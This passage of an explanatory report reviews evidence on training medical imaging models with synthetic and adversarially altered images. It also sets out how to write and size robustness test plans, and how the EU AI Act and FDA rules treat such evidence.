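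AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on a cut-off. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst groups shrank by 16% on average in the external collections. For groups defined by sex and race, it fell from 0.051 to 0.038 in CheXpert but stayed at 0.149 in MIMIC-CXR. For groups defined by age and sex in PadChest, it grew slightly, from 0.295 to 0.315. Many of the confidence intervals overlap. There is firmer evidence that AUROC rose in nearly every group, so the average did not improve by making results worse for some groups.

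### How typical are these gains?

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies that trained medical image models on generated images. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised AUROC by a median of 4.0% and accuracy by 4.3%, but raised the Dice score for outlining structures by only 1.2%. Training on synthetic images alone usually gave worse results than training on real ones, with a median fall in Dice of 10.2%. Peng and colleagues' small classifiers, trained only on images from Nano Banana, also did worse than classifiers trained on real images.

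The medians may be too favourable, because researchers are less likely to publish a method that did not help. More than 80% of the studies lacked the sample sizes or measures of variation needed to combine their results properly, and the reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 to have a low risk of bias. They call for external validation before clinical use.

*Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports that synthetic images improved a classifier's generalisation. The researchers trained a generator on bone scans from 9,170 patients at one centre and added its images to a small, separate training set for the classifier. They then tested the classifier on 6,448 patients at four other sites with different scanners and radioactive tracers.

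This design also suggests that a hospital with only a few hundred scans, too few to train a good generator, could use one from a larger centre. The hospital would gain some of the information in the larger centre's data without receiving its patients' scans. The larger centre would still have to check that the generator does not reproduce scans of individual patients.

### Learning the simulator instead of the disease

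Training on synthetic images can fail to carry over to real patients because generated images often have a detectable signature, which may be invisible to people. If that signature predicts the label in the training data, a classifier can rely on it instead of the anatomy.

Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, trained an image classifier to distinguish two standard ultrasound views of the heart, one showing two chambers and the other four. They deliberately linked each view to whether the image was real or synthetic. In the most extreme version, every two-chamber training image was real and every four-chamber image was synthetic. The classifier did well on new images with the same pattern, but its accuracy was close to zero when the pattern was reversed. Guessing would have given 50%, so the classifier had learned to separate real images from synthetic ones almost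 perfectly, and almost nothing about how the two views differ.

A developer could easily make a milder version of this mistake. A hospital with thousands of normal scans and few scans of a rare disease might generate only diseased scans. The classifier could then learn to label generated images as diseased, score well on a test set built the same way, and miss the disease in real patients. Generating both normal and diseased images reduces the risk. In the heart experiment, accuracy was stable when real and synthetic images were about equally common in both views.

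Simulated defects can also carry a recognizable pattern. Wang, Noll and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated MRI Artifacts*, built a program that imitates seven faults in brain scans. They warned against simply adding its output to training data because they expected a neural network to learn the program's noise pattern instead of the changes that real faults produce. They did not test this, but an experiment with X-rays gives their warning some support.

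Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data*, trained models to outline the collarbones. Patients sometimes stand at an angle to the detector, but few real training images show this, so the team simulated X-rays from CT scans with the patient turned by up to 20 degrees in either direction. They trained one model on real X-rays alone, a second on real X-rays and simulated ones with almost no rotation, and a third on real X-rays and simulated ones at all angles. The scores are Dice coefficients on a scale from 0 to 100.

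| Training images | Simulated, 12–20° one way | Simulated, 12–20° the other way | Simulated, facing forward | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 79.1 | 76.7 | 83.8 | 92.6 |
| Real and forward-facing simulated | 87.1 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| Real and simulated at all angles | 88.5 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 92.3 |

The third model scored 9.4 and 12.2 points higher than the first on strongly rotated patients. The second model, which had trained on no strongly rotated patients, scored 8.0 and 9.3 points higher than the first, so the rotated training images added only 1.4 and 2.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from adapting to simulated X-rays. It may also have come from learning a different style of outline, because experts drew the outlines on the real X-rays and software drew them on the CT scans.

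On 350 real X-rays, neither model trained with simulated images did better than the model trained without them. The rotated images may still help, since most real X-rays show well-positioned patients and the test may have included few rotated ones. Fok and colleagues plan to collect real X-rays at known angles, which would show whether they do.

Generated images may also be too easy to classify. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) trained classifiers on real images of injuries, then tested them on about 50 hand-picked images from each of several generators. The classifiers recognised the injuries more often in the generated images than in comparable real ones, though hand-picking probably favoured clear images. Even so, a model learns little from cases it already gets right, and developers usually need the hard ones.

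### Other perturbations and clean images

Training can also protect a model against one change but leave it vulnerable to others, as the MedMNIST-C results suggest. Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist simulated damage in everyday photographs often did no better on new photographs.

Adversarial training is the most specific of the three methods because it prepares the model for a particular kind of search. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, fine-tuning and testing the model on questions from OmniMedVQA and using PGD to alter the images in both stages.

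| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 92.8% | 82.3% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 56 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain over the original model was smaller, at about 23 points, because ordinary fine-tuning had made the model much easier to attack. A version trained to reason before answering did slightly better under attack, at 84.5%, and slightly worse on clean images, at 91.5%.

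Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only PGD attacks on images, not other attack methods or changes to the text. Their results also do not show how models handle blur, metal streaks or a different scanner. PGD uses the model's own calculations to find the most harmful pattern of pixels, and ordinary defects do not arise that way.

The protection has a price on clean images, where accuracy fell by about 2.7 points. If attackers altered a share f of the images in a hospital, adversarial training would increase overall accuracy only when

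f × 56.2 > (1 − f) × 2.7,

or when f is above about 4.6%. A hospital that expects almost no attacks would get more wrong answers from the hardened model. It might still accept them if a successful attack could do exceptional harm, but it would have to weigh that harm against the extra everyday errors.

Performance on clean data does not always drop. RoentGen-v2's images improved results at the home hospital when the developers used them for pretraining, and Robust-MMR did as well as the best older method on ordinary VQA-RAD questions. A developer can easily check for a drop by running the model on the original test set before and after the extra training.

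### Tests in hospitals and on language models

Nobody appears to have published a prospective or in-hospital comparison of a medical image model trained on synthetic cases and the same model without that training. The external X-rays and bone scans came from real patients, but the researchers collected the results retrospectively. Their tests did not show whether the classifier changed a radiologist's decision or affected the patient's outcome.

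A hospital could start with a small, low-risk comparison by running both versions on the same incoming scans without showing the results to its staff. If the hardened version corrected 3% of the other version's answers and introduced errors in 1%, about 780 scans with reliable diagnoses would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring benefits to patients would take a much larger trial.

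There also appears to be no study that trains one version of a medical language model with altered or generated cases and another without them, then tests both on real patients. The closest is *RSIMed* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on rare disease diagnosis to train a model with 27 billion parameters. It then tested the model on different work, such as consultations and clinical writing, using the HealthBench Professional benchmark. After an adjustment for answer length, the model scored 0.303 out of 1, which was 0.012 higher than the original model. On difficult but legitimate requests, the score rose from 0.174 to 0.212.

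The model also improved on prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, although its training had not targeted safety. These results suggest that training on one medical task can help with others. They don't show what synthetic cases contribute, because the baseline was the model before any of this training, and another language model graded the answers.

The AMIE trial in Boston used real patients, but Brodeur and colleagues had no version of the system trained without simulated patients to compare it with.

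## How should a robustness test be specified, and what do regulators accept?

After testing and retraining a model, a developer still has to show that it is reliable enough for a particular job. This requires a list of conditions the model must handle and a pass mark for each, preferably written before the test begins. Few developers publish evidence this specific. In 2025, Xian and colleagues reviewed what developers had reported for just over 50 biomedical models.

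| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that developers tested five on data from external sites and only two on synthetic data. The most common evidence, consistent performance on several datasets, is also weak because it is usually unclear how the datasets are related. Two datasets from similar hospitals with similar scanners test much the same thing.

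### Listing the likely failures

Xian and colleagues want developers to write a robustness specification for each task, listing the conditions most likely to cause problems in use. Each test links a cause, such as a patient moving in the scanner, to the performance that matters, such as whether the report still mentions the tumour. One of their two example specifications, for a chatbot about non-prescription medicines, includes typos, drug interactions, missing patient information, and requests for drugs that do not exist.

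The usual alternative is to search for failures among all changes within a set distance of the original. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 versions with one letter replaced, about 3 million with two replaced and about 2.5 billion with three. Almost all of these are strings nobody would type. The limit also excludes some mistakes that people do make. For example, turning "amlodipine" into "amiloride" takes five single-letter edits, so a search limited to three would miss it.

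A specification is therefore the better basis for estimating everyday errors, but it covers only what its writers thought of. The second example, for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, has a sensible list of ten conditions, but it omits unusual anatomy, false information in the patient's record and image slices in reverse order. All three have caused errors in tests of other VLMs. Xian and colleagues recommend testing altered organ shapes and orientations elsewhere in the same paper, but they did not include them in this list.

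Developers can also use a published list of test conditions to decide what to train for. The MedMNIST-C results suggest that a model trained on the listed conditions could pass them all and be much less prepared for an unlisted one.

Xian and colleagues accept that the two approaches can be combined, which seems sensible. A tester could spend most of the budget on the listed conditions, keep some cases secret, and use the rest for an open search. Xian and colleagues also suggest using the specification as a template for reporting failures after release. The template would need a space for failures that fit none of its headings, because the specification does not yet cover them.

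### A test plan for an MRI report assistant

Xian and colleagues do not say how many cases each condition needs or what result should count as a failure. The plan below fills in these details for six conditions based on their MRI list. The pass marks are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own with its radiologists.

| Condition | Suitable cases | How to check the answer | Measure | Fails if |
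|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners from four manufacturers | Real, 300 patients per manufacturer | Two radiologists read each scan and a third settles disagreements | Reports that miss or invent an important finding | More than 20 errors for any manufacturer |
| Patient movement | Synthetic motion added to 300 patients' clean scans, plus real repeat scans | A radiologist confirms that the finding is still visible | Drop in the share of findings reported | The drop exceeds 5 points |
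| Side of the lesion | Real scans of 300 patients, half of them mirrored | Radiologists mark the side, and mirroring reverses it | Reports that name the wrong side | Any error |
| Change over time | Real pairs of scans from 300 patients, half with the dates swapped | Two radiologists measure the lesion in both scans | Reports that confuse growth with shrinkage | More than 8 errors |
| Typos and rewording | Synthetic, one altered request for each of 300 patients | A clinician confirms that the request means the same | Share of reports whose findings change, minus the share that change when the original request is repeated | The difference exceeds 3 points |
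| Wrong type of image | Real CT scans and X-rays from 300 patients, submitted as MRI | The hospital's records show the type of scan | MRI reports written anyway | Any error |

Testing a model across scanners calls for real cases, because manufacturers' machines differ in many ways at once and a simulation would include only the differences its designers knew about. Patient movement is easier to simulate, and adding it to a clean scan shows exactly what the movement changed. Testing on the repeat scans then shows whether the model makes the same mistakes when a patient really moved.

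The mirrored scans and swapped dates are synthetic cases that take almost no effort to create. If a tumour grew from 10 to 15 millimetres between two scans, swapping the dates makes it appear to shrink from 15 to 10, and a correct report must describe the shrinkage. The tester must also mirror or remove any markers in the image and make sure that the old dates do not appear elsewhere in the record.

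Refusals of readable MRI scans have to count as errors in the first test, because a model that refused every request would pass the last one. However, the MRI specification allows the assistant to refuse very poor images, and the right answer is then to request a new scan.

The list also requires conversations of up to 15 turns that involve comparing up to five images. Testing this at scale would need simulated radiologists, but simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so a small trial with real radiologists would be a better start.

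### What zero failures in 300 cases proves

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

With no failures in 300 cases, the upper limit is 0.99%, so a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. The same method gives the other pass marks in the plan. The upper limit is just under 10% for 20 errors in 300 cases and just under 5% for 8.

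A rule that allows no failures is simple but rejects many good models. A model that fails on 0.2% of cases has only a 55% chance of passing a 300-case test under this rule. Allowing up to four failures in 1,000 cases also keeps the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, and the same model would pass about 95% of the time. The larger test needs more than three times as many cases, which may be worthwhile to avoid rejecting a good model over one bad answer.

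The limit also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If reviewers miss one failure in five, zero observed failures in 300 cases only shows that the true rate is below about 1.2%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the population the cases came from. Suppose the 300 scans are a random sample from a hospital where 2% of scans come from an old machine. The sample will contain about six scans from that machine, and zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. If the hospital treats only adults, the test gives no limit for children. With synthetic cases, the limit applies only to the population that the generator or editing program produces.

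### Why 300 edits of ten images are not enough

A tester with only ten scans could make 30 edited versions of each and report 300 cases. The formula would give the wrong limit, because a model's results on versions of the same scan tend to match.

Suppose a model always fails on one kind of tumour, which 10% of patients have, and never fails on anything else. With 300 different patients, the chance of missing the problem is 0.9³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. With ten patients, the chance that none of them has this tumour is

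0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

In about a third of such tests, the tester would find no failures in 300 images and conclude that the failure rate was below 1% when it was 10%.

Statisticians often handle this with an effective sample size. For N cases made from originals with m versions each, it is roughly

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between results on two versions of the same original. When r is 0, the edits count as 300 independent cases. When r is 0.1 they count as about 77, when it is 0.5 as about 19, and when it is 1 as only ten. Zero failures in ten cases gives an upper limit of 26%.

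A test with no failures cannot be used to estimate r, since every result is the same. The safe choice is to assume that r is 1 and count patients instead of images. This also applies to real data when a test includes many slices from each patient's scan.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. An MRI report assistant sold for diagnosis would probably be high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker does not intend it for medical use usually would not, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

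Article 15 contains the binding rules on robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives its text, under which providers of high-risk systems must:

- reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life
- state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use
- make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people
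- protect it against attacks, where appropriate including adversarial examples
- control feedback loops if the system keeps learning after release.

The article does not set a pass mark, require external data or say whether synthetic cases count as evidence. Instead, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, and Xian and colleagues find the Act too vague to guide tests for particular medical tasks. A specification with pass marks would give a developer something concrete to defend as "appropriate", though no authority has to accept it.

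Because developers also have a duty to deal with adversarial examples, testing only everyday conditions may not be enough. Tests for typos and patient movement don't measure how well a model withstands deliberate attacks.

### When the rules apply to medical devices

Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left Article 15 itself unchanged.

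| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 1 August 2027 | The Commission publishes guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as those for medical devices |
| By 2 August 2027 | The Commission specifies which requirements may be limited where product law already gives equal protection |
| By 28 January 2028 | The organisations that certify medical devices, called notified bodies, apply for designation under the AI Act if they want to keep assessing high-risk AI |
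| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules, including Article 15, begin to apply to medical devices |
| By 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply too |

The second deadline matters for robustness because Article 15 is one of the requirements the Commission may limit, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

Systems already on the market by August 2028 are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a company that sells its first copy in July 2028 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15, except where the 2030 deadline applies. Existing medical device law still covers such a product.

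The notified body that assesses the device will check the AI requirements in the same procedure, so developers will not need a separate approval for the AI. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points to guidance document MDCG 2025-6, in which the EU's medical device group and AI Board explain this arrangement. The 2026 regulation also lets developers test AI medical devices in real-world conditions, under the AI Act's safeguards, before selling them, although other laws on such testing still apply. Such testing could help with the shortage of real cases.

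A provider may use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be effective. The provider therefore has to consider synthetic data first. To show that it would not be effective, a provider could cite evidence like the CT study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which synthetic patients gave large errors in the best-represented groups.

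### A pending change to the device rules

The timetable may change again for medical devices. The AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in its Section A, including medical devices. Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, but the regulation adopted in July kept them in Section A.

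In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of the device laws that would also take devices out of the Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations with a commercial interest in more testing, criticised the committee's text for its exemptions from the AI Act.

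Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. National governments adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, but neither position is law. TÜV-Verband argues in *Medizinprodukte* that the governments' position too would lower the safety requirements for AI.

A move to Section B might not end the duty to show robustness. Team-NB says that if devices had moved earlier in 2026, the AI Act's requirements would have become part of the device laws' own safety requirements. A developer planning a product for 2028 would be wise to prepare evidence of robustness anyway.

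### Rules, guidance and staff research in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its regulations bind manufacturers, but its guidance gives current recommendations, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. Research by FDA staff is neither regulation nor guidance, even when it comes with software that anyone can use.

ScoreCard, the toolkit for checking synthetic images, is research by FDA staff. Kahaki and colleagues state that their findings do not necessarily represent the FDA's official position, and that their results do not establish that the datasets they examined are suitable for any particular clinical task. A developer can use ScoreCard to describe a synthetic test set, but cannot present a good result as proof that the FDA accepts the set as evidence. Kahaki and colleagues quote their definition of synthetic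 medical data from an FDA glossary, which is an educational resource and sets no requirements.

Another US rule, HTI-1 from the federal office for health information technology, covers medical AI that hospitals use in their record systems. As of August 2025, Xian and colleagues found that it dealt mainly with transparency about predictive tools and lacked detailed robustness requirements.

A developer who wants to use synthetic cases in an application to the FDA should check the agency's current guidance for that type of device and discuss the test plan with the agency before testing begins. The plan should say which conditions rely on synthetic cases, how experts checked the answers, and how many different patients the cases came from.
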